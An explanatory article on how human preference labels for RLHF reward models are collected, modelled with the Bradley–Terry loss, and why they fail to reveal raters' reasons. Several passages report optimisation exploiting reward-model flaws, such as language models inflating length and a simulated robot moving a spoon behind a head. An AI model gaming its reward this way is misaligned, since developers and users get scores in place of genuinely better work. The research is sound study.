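# Human preference labels for reward models: what raters respond to and how the features behind their choices are identified

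## How are preference labels collected, and what does a reward model do with them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summarization around 2019 and to general assistants from 2022. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

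The people who compare responses are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and the record of a single choice is a preference label. Developers use these labels because nobody can write a formula for a clear, tactful or useful answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) adds the practical reason that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A label does not include the rater's reason for the choice, and much of the research on preference data is aimed at recovering that reason.

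### One label from start to finish

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per customer and filtered personal details out of the training data. Raters wrote the prompts for the very first models, because customers rarely sent the original GPT-3 prompts that looked like instructions. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing (the paper's example is a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach) and 11.2% asked for ideas. Few such requests have a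 right answer to check a response against.

A language model picks each word partly at random from the likely continuations, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. Ouyang and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt. Most came from a model they had already trained on human-written demonstrations, and some came from later versions trained with reinforcement learning.

A rater then ranked the responses from best to worst. OpenAI had hired 40 contractors for this work based on a screening test, and wrote instructions for them that it later released. A ranking of four responses, as in the paper's diagram, yields six pairwise results, such as A over B and A over C. Each result is stored as a prompt, a winner and a loser. The dataset covered about 33,000 training prompts.

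*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces a preference record from the PRISM dataset. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from Google's Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", notes that political positions can change and recommends checking recent sources. The rater chose GPT-4's answer, which is more up to date, longer and more cautious. The record would be the same whichever of these differences led to the choice.

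### What the designers have to settle

OpenAI itself picked and briefed the small group of contractors for InstructGPT. Developers of the most popular models now rely on professional workforces, often hired through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a small contract of this kind, worth about $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on a long document of instructions, priorities and corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while the instructions are still being revised. Other developers show ordinary users two responses side by side in the product and ask which is better.

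Raters can also be given almost no instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a project at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They split the work into two tasks. In one, raters asked the model for help with a text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the other, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* response. The two sets of judgments conflict, since the more helpful answer to someone planning a robbery is also the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, though a model trained on a mixture could learn both.

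Projects also differ in how raters record their preferences. Some let a rater who sees little difference between two responses mark a tie, and others don't. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Bai and colleagues used eight points, and an even number forces the rater to lean one way. Some projects instead ask raters to score each response from 1 to 5, then build pairs by matching the top-rated response with a lower-rated one. Most developers discard how strong the preference was and keep only its direction, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one count the same in training.

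The last decision is where to get the responses. Lambert reports a working assumption among practitioners that the best labels compare responses from the model being trained or its close relatives, because each model family has its own writing style and the reward model will have to score responses in that style. But the responses also need to differ from each other. If two responses are equally formal, the rater's choice gives no evidence about whether raters like formality, and two samples from one model may be alike in many ways.

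When raters judge every turn of a conversation, it usually continues from the response they chose, so their early choices shape later prompts. Lambert also lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

### Five public datasets

Studies of what raters respond to need public preference data, which is scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Researchers therefore reuse a few older or purpose-built datasets.

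| Dataset | Who chooses | What they are asked | Where the responses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | To pick the more helpful and honest response or, in the provocation task, the more harmful one | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a free website | To enter any prompt and vote for the better response, "tie" or "both are bad" | Two anonymous models out of more than 50 |
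| PRISM | Raters in a research study | To start a "values-guided" conversation and judge the responses | 21 models, sampled so as to give varied output |
| Community Alignment | Raters in a research study | The same instruction as in PRISM | One model, prompted for four responses with diverse values |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Readers of Reddit | Nothing; they upvote answers that they like | Answers that people posted on Reddit |

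HH-RLHF is the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless). Anthropic collected it in three rounds, the first using its initial models. In the second, an early reward model had screened the responses. In the third, the responses came from models that the team retrained with RLHF roughly every week. The later pairs therefore compare better responses than the earlier pairs do.

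Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a way to rank models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses pairwise votes because a crowd of strangers could not be held to one scoring scheme. Visitors see the models' names only after voting, and if they cannot decide, they may keep chatting until they prefer one model. By January 2024 the site had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, 77% of them in English. The paper lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users for HH-RLHF. The average is fewer than three conversations per person in the Arena and nearly 2,400 in HH-RLHF, so one prolific crowdworker's quirks can affect HH-RLHF more than any single visitor's could affect the Arena data. Responses average 269 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Arena and 79 in HH-RLHF.

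PRISM and Community Alignment are useful to compare because their raters had the same instruction and only the responses differed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared how responses vary within each dataset. PRISM's responses come from 21 models, and those to a question about abortion or religion differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the responses differ in substance, such as whether they mention environmental concerns or offer practical steps. A researcher studying how raters feel about refusals will therefore learn more from PRISM, regardless of what either group of raters thinks.

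Unlike the other datasets, Stanford Human Preferences takes its labels from Reddit votes. The readers weren't asked to compare answers and may not have read the two side by side. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt for an AI judge to predict these labels by guessing which of two answers would get more upvotes. The prompt includes a reminder that people upvote what is interesting or entertaining as well as what is helpful. A reward model fitted to such data learns what is popular on Reddit, which differs from what a paid rater would call helpful.

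### How choices become scores

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the score. The model takes in the prompt and one response together, and the new layer computes the score from the model's internal representation of that text, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B.

Raters supply choices and never scores, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. Most use the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that A beats B at

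$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher.

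Training adjusts the network so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss, which for one label with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

With natural logarithms the loss comes out as follows.

| Lead of A over B in score | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
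|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer. The rater chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. Had the rater chosen Zuma, the loss would have been 2.13. Training pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Unexpected labels therefore move the scores most, whether the reward model was wrong or the rater clicked the wrong button.

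When raters disagree, no set of scores can fit every label. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the average loss is 0.69 for a score gap of 0, 0.58 for a gap of 1, and 0.67 for a gap of 2. The loss is lowest almost exactly at 1, the gap that predicts a 73% win rate. The gap therefore reflects how *consistently* raters pick one response, which may differ from how much better that response is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a major one that half the raters miss. In a live conversation, each pair has only one rater, so the reward model can estimate a rate like 73% only by pooling similar pairs.

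Two further consequences follow from the formula. Adding 10 points to every response leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues bring out the second with a simplified reward model, in which the score is a weighted sum $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$ of the numbers $\phi$ in the network's representation. The gap between two responses is then

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \eta^\top \big[\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)\big],$$

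and fitting the weights $\eta$ becomes a logistic regression on the *differences* between the responses. Whatever the two have in common cancels out, and no quantity of labels will reveal its weight. The same equation works with features that people can name. Put word count and number of bullet points in place of $\phi$, and the regression estimates how strongly each goes along with winning.

The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption. It places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it makes predictions even about pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Lambert warns that measured preferences may not be transitive (a rater may favour A over B, B over C and C over A), and that a single score can hide differences between groups of users by averaging over them. He still regards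 the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

Some developers have tried to put the discarded strength of preference back in. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap inside the loss, larger for pairs in which one response was clearly better:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big).$$

When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta dropped the margin term in Llama 3 because it saw diminishing gains from it at larger scale.

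Chatbot Arena uses the same formula to score whole models instead of single responses, and it ranks the models by their fitted scores.

### What the scores are for

Once a reward model exists, developers no longer need a rater for every response. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. In the usual form of this stage, the quantity to maximize is

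$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has drifted from the second, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the language model can wander into odd text on which the reward model happens to give high scores.

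Raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size (175 billion parameters) about 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

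Bai and colleagues tested how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. They split their preference labels in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized a language model against the first, and tracked its scores on both. The two scores roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit peculiarities of the first instead of writing better responses by the standard that both halves shared. Larger reward models were less prone to this than small ones. The test cannot detect biases common to both halves of the labels. If raters in both halves favour longer answers for no good reason, for example, both reward models will learn that preference and their scores will not diverge.

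Developers can also use the labels without reinforcement learning. They can sample many responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, and any quirk in the raters' choices can also reach the final model this way.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Turning a raw text predictor into an assistant once relied almost entirely on human comparisons, but it now also uses other sources of feedback. Lambert divides the process into three parts: training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. The third is the newest and is now used for much of the training in mathematics and code. Preferences remain the main tool for style and other qualities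 that no program can check.

Even in these comparisons, the rater is often a language model. Anthropic pioneered a method in which a model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. Such AI labels are now routine, in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. More recently, developers have had models write a checklist for each prompt and grade responses against it, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a verifiable answer.

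AI labels have not replaced human ones. Academic studies find that the two give comparable results on chat tasks, while some later work on broader tests gets the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model. This understates human bias, since Lambert also lists people's preference for long and agreeable answers among the known problems of preference data. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the balance of human and AI labels behind their latest models is unknown outside those companies.

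## Why does a choice between two responses not say what was preferred?

Suppose someone asks a language model how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One response says three to four days, adds advice on cooling the rice quickly, and has a warm tone. The other is a curt "about two weeks". The rater picks the first response, which is more accurate, longer and friendlier. Any of these qualities, or any mixture of them, could explain the choice, and the preference label doesn't show which.

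More labels help only if some of the new pairs break the pattern. In the simplified reward model from the last section, the score is a weighted sum of features, and we can let each feature be either present or absent. If raters choose the accurate, long and friendly response 88% of the time, the three weights must add up to 2. Here are four of the infinitely many sets of weights that do, with the win rates they predict.

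| Weights on accuracy, length, friendliness | Accurate, long, friendly beats inaccurate, short, curt | Accurate, short, curt beats inaccurate, long, friendly | Long, curt beats short, friendly (equally accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 0, 2, 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| 0, 0, 2 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 50% |

A million more pairs like the rice example would make the 88% estimate very precise but would not rule out any of the four rows. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Its usual cause in preference data is confounding, in which two features occur together and an analyst or a reward model attributes the effect of one to the other. Pairs in which the features favor different responses can distinguish between the rows.

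More than one reason may explain the same choice. A rater who doesn't know how long rice keeps has to guess which response is accurate, and may assume the longer one is better informed. Length then influences the choice, though the rater would honestly give accuracy as the reason. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses in PRISM, and found that the reasons people gave for their choices matched their perceptions of the response more closely than its measured features. Asking raters why they chose a response is useful, but it doesn't establish which of its features influenced them.

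### What a dataset is able to measure

Movva and colleagues split the process behind a preference dataset into three factors. With $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for the responses and $\ell$ for the label,

$$\Pr(x, A, B, \ell) = \Pr(x) \cdot \Pr(A, B \mid x) \cdot \Pr(\ell \mid x, A, B).$$

The prompt and response factors determine which preferences are measurable, meaning which features differ between paired responses often enough for the labels to show whether raters like them. The label factor determines which preferences raters express, meaning which features predict their choices. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If the two responses in each pair always share the same values, those values cancel out of the score gap, as does anything else the responses have in common. A reward model trained on this dataset will still give different scores to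 a secular and a traditional response, but the labels don't constrain that difference.

When a feature doesn't predict choices, either raters don't care about it or the responses hardly differ in it. Researchers can check how much the responses differ before collecting any labels, since they need only the prompts and responses.

Pair construction can also reverse an association. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares 17 sets of labelled pairs. Choosing the more verbose response matches the label 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. The more accurate response wins more than half the time in all 17. The sets differ in what their labels are meant to capture as well as in their pairs, so pairing alone does not explain the reversal. Still, whether longer responses tend to win depends on the dataset.

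*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the same limit more formally. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the labels encode only the probability that one response beats the other. Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, training is guaranteed to recover these probabilities only for pairs that the dataset could contain. The paper also shows that the training loss weights each kind of pair by how often it occurs. If accurate but short responses are rarely compared with inaccurate but long ones, a reward model can get those pairs badly wrong with little effect on its training loss.

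### How rare the useful pairs become

How rare conflicting pairs are depends on how strongly the features correlate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work this out for two features, such as truthfulness and following instructions. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between the two responses on each feature. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The rater makes no mistakes and picks the first response whenever

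$$\alpha\,\delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_2 > 0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight that an analyst would like to know. If one response is better on both features, it wins whatever $\alpha$ is, and the label carries no information about the weight. Only pairs in which the features conflict can help, and their share is

$$\Pr(\delta_1 \text{ and } \delta_2 \text{ have opposite signs}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

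The formula follows from a geometric argument. Write $\delta_2 = \rho\,\delta_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal variable independent of $\delta_1$. Plotted on axes $\delta_1$ and $\varepsilon$, the points are spread evenly in every direction around the origin. $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ each change sign across a line through the origin, and the two lines meet at an angle of $\arccos(\rho)$. The signs differ inside two opposite wedges of that angle, which together cover a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle. This fraction is the probability that the signs differ, and it equals the expression above.

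| Correlation $\rho$ | Conflicting pairs per 1,000 | Labels needed to estimate one weight equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1× |
| 0.3 | 403 | 1.1× |
| 0.6 | 295 | 1.6× |
| 0.9 | 144 | 5.3× |
| 0.99 | 45 | 50× |

The last column uses a standard result for linear regression, in which the variance of each estimated weight grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This result holds roughly for logistic regression when most choices are close. Because real raters are inconsistent, the win rate depends on how large each difference is, so the non-conflicting pairs are slightly informative too. The weights can therefore be estimated at any correlation below 1, but imprecisely, and a few odd labels among the 144 conflicting pairs can shift them a lot.

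Almost all of the imprecision is in how the weight is divided between the two features. By the same regression result, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the variance of the estimated *sum* of the two weights by about half and multiplies the variance of their estimated *difference* by ten. An analyst can be confident that raters like responses that are truthful and follow instructions, but have little idea which of the two qualities they like.

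In practice, correlations between rated qualities vary widely. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by an AI judge, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following, which would mean about 283 conflicting pairs per 1,000 if the normal model held. In the human ratings of *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94, which would mean about 108 under the same model. The 0.94 is hard to interpret because raters may have judged helpfulness largely by correctness, in which case the correlation is itself evidence of what they value. Verbosity and helpfulness correlate at only 0.06 in the same dataset.

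Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested the effect on actual reward models. They drew training sets of 15,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a different correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled the pairs with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. The reward models received the text and the labels, but not the feature scores. The test pairs either had the same correlation as the training pairs or were all conflicting.

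| Correlation in training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder at every correlation, including 0, so the useful comparison is down each column. As the correlation rises to 0.9, accuracy drops by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. A developer who looked only at familiar pairs would barely notice the drop. Because the labels are simulated, the experiment is evidence about reward models and not about raters, but the correct weights are known only because of the simulation.

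### What it takes to read a weight as a cause

Movva and colleagues caution that the features they find correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. A feature *causes* raters to choose a response if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions under which ordinary preference data can be used to identify such effects.

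- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice this rater would make when shown this prompt and these responses.
- Unconfoundedness: no unrecorded fact affects both which pairs a rater sees and which responses the rater prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for raw text, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Two assumptions about features can replace it. Latent sufficiency requires that some manageable set of features captures everything in the text that affects the rater's judgment. Latent positivity requires that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

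Latent positivity and sufficiency are both hard to satisfy. Complete answers usually take some space, so few responses are both complete and succinct, and latent positivity nearly fails for that combination. Sufficiency fails whenever an analyst omits a feature that matters. For example, a regression of votes on length and formatting that omits accuracy will attribute part of accuracy's effect to length.

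Unconfoundedness requires that no unrecorded trait of the raters affects both which responses they see and which they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a population that includes medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get responses full of jargon, and like them. Other users ask simpler questions and get plainer responses. Jargon will win in this dataset largely because the people who see it tend to like it, and a reward model trained without information about who the experts are may favour jargon for everybody. This risk arises whenever raters write their own prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Researchers can reduce it by assigning prompts to raters at random, or by recording the relevant facts about each rater and adjusting for them.

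HH-RLHF is an extreme case, because its two tasks tied the rater's goal to the type of prompt. Nobody judged the helpfulness of a response to a hostile prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset in which other researchers had filled these gaps with synthetic labels, and they varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's goal. When the match rate rose from 50% to 100%, a basic reward model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% on matched pairs and fell from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched pairs. A more elaborate design, trained to ignore the type of prompt, did better on mismatched pairs at a 90% match rate (58.9% against 55.9%). At 100% it scored 53.5%, slightly worse than the basic model. A better architecture can get more out of a small number of informative pairs, but it can't replace them. The assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, though,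 and combining data from several settings can sometimes identify a cause even when one or more assumptions fail.

Even a correctly identified effect reflects both how much raters care about a feature and how easily they notice it. If half of raters choose a response with a factual error, they may not mind the error or may not have seen it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot in general separate value, attention and default habits of choosing. In its case study of perceptual judgments, response times and eye movements carried information, missing from the choices, about the size of a difference. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two responses also cannot reveal correlations between the rewards of different responses, while choices of the best of three can.

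"Cause" also has two meanings in this literature. For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a causal feature is one that affects the rater's choice. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the word only for attributes that determine a response's true quality, such as factuality and relevance, and call length and formatting spurious. If raters simply enjoy long answers, length is causal in the first sense but spurious in the second. Rewriting a response to change only its length can show whether length affects the choice, but judging whether it should requires some other measure of quality.

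In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of medical responses and also rated the responses for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation in their choices than those two safety ratings did. However, Elhassan and colleagues classed completeness as a surface feature, and a complete medical answer may well be a better one.

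### Why accurate predictions don't reveal the reason

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it correctly predicts labels held out from training. These labels normally come from the same raters and the same kinds of pairs as the training data, so the same features are correlated in both. If raters prefer accurate responses and those are nearly always longer, a reward model that scores responses by length will still predict the held-out labels well.

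Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this with simulated robots whose true reward they had written themselves. In one task, a robot arm brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth. A reward model trained on more than 52,000 comparisons predicted 97.6% of new ones correctly. But in nearly all the examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model had learned to use the *signed* distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute size. The two agree in front of the mouth, but behind the head the signed distance is negative, which the reward model scored as even better. A robot trained on these scores moved the spoon towards the back of the head and succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, a reward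 model with 92.8% accuracy produced a robot that succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for one trained on the true reward. The reward models also scored these poor behaviours above the successful ones, so the failures came from the scores and not from the robots' training.

The mistake was harmless while the spoon stayed in front of the face. It mattered once the robot began searching for high scores, because the search led to places where the two distances disagree. Similarly, a language model can make a response longer more easily than it can make it more accurate, so if the reward model rewards length, training can raise scores through length alone. The conflicting pairs that were rare in the preference data then become common among the responses the reward model scores.

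The best early evidence for language models is indirect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same preference data, and repeated this for several model sizes and tasks. The 25 differed only in the random seeds used for initial training and fine-tuning. Their accuracies on the helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF had a standard deviation of at most 0.7 percentage points. Yet two reward models from different initial training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses scored highest. Some of these disagreements must be near-ties, but reward models from other initial runs also scored a model's top response considerably lower than reward models from the same run did, and this gap persisted in larger models. Disagreement grew further when the team trained a language model against one of the reward models. The labels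 had not determined how to score unusual responses, so the reward models scored them differently. Bai and colleagues' split-half test may understate the problem, since both of their reward models started from the same initial training.

Correlations between features can also change without any optimization. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between true quality and its causes would hold if the raters or the model writing the responses changed, while correlations with length or formatting might not. A reward model that has learned the wrong reason for raters' choices may therefore fail just because a developer applies it to a new model family with a different writing style.

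Later papers also treat accuracy as an incomplete guide. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, treats good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models failed to produce better language models. One possible explanation is that the reward models misattribute the reasons for raters' choices. Another is that their scores vary too little. Pukdee and colleagues point to findings that a language model learns faster from scores that vary widely between responses, and a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the responses nearly the same score.

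## How far does a label depend on the rater, the wording and the moment?

The explanations of raters' choices so far all depend on raters having stable preferences. Someone who picks the long, friendly answer about cooked rice may care about accuracy, length or warmth, but should pick it again if the same pair comes up next week. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer the same question differently when asked again. If a rater would have chosen the other response on another day, or after a slightly different question, then part of what an analyst finds in the labels comes from the day or the question rather than the responses.

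### Answers without a settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this older research to preference labels in *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that developers have spent years refining how to combine labels and almost no time checking whether the labels record preferences at all.

People may answer questions on which they hold no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many respondents might as well have answered at random. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers substantially. Raters are under similar pressure to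 give an answer, especially when the interface doesn't allow ties.

People also sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different decisions, although the two phrases mean the same thing. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people assemble them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences carry some information, since the considerations are the person's own, but different ones may come to mind at another moment. The gamble result also matters for projects that convert scores into pairs, because a direct comparison might have produced a different winner.

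A third difficulty is that raters with firm preferences may understand the question differently. To one rater "helpful" may mean informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third easy to act on. Psychometricians call it measurement non-invariance when one question measures different things in different people. Each rater could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. To find it, researchers have to interview raters about how they read the question, or look for groups whose answers follow different patterns.

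Ghafouri and colleagues expect these problems mostly on value-laden or ambiguous questions. They accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Measuring how consistent raters are requires having the same person judge the same thing more than once, which popular preference datasets rarely do. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that come close. In PRISM, raters scored responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts by how harmful it would be to answer them. Both use scales of about 100 points. The team looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

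| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs with the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates are hard to interpret. For PRISM, a robustness check in the paper's appendix applies the same similarity threshold and finds 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent, with no explanation for the gap from 19.9%. The higher rate is also nearly the same for loosely similar prompts (54.0%) and identical ones (54.8%). If small changes in wording were causing the inconsistency, the rate should fall as the prompts become more similar. More likely, many of the pairs contain different responses, which deserve different scores. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had identical responses.

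The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is meant to be worse than the other. In one such pair, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, one with a description of its injuries and one without. By the appendix's definitions, the rater had correctly scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons.

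Two smaller analyses provide better evidence. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same rater gave identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
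| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The neutral answer about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive, so it is easy to understand why a rater would change their mind about it. It is much harder to think of a preference that would move a greeting's score from 10 to 100. But the team selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical responses received similar scores, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but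 generic content was one of their grounds for doing so. The greeting's score might have changed for another reason, for example because the rater compared it with the other responses on the screen.

In PluriHarms, the team judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons, raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a prompt asking for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

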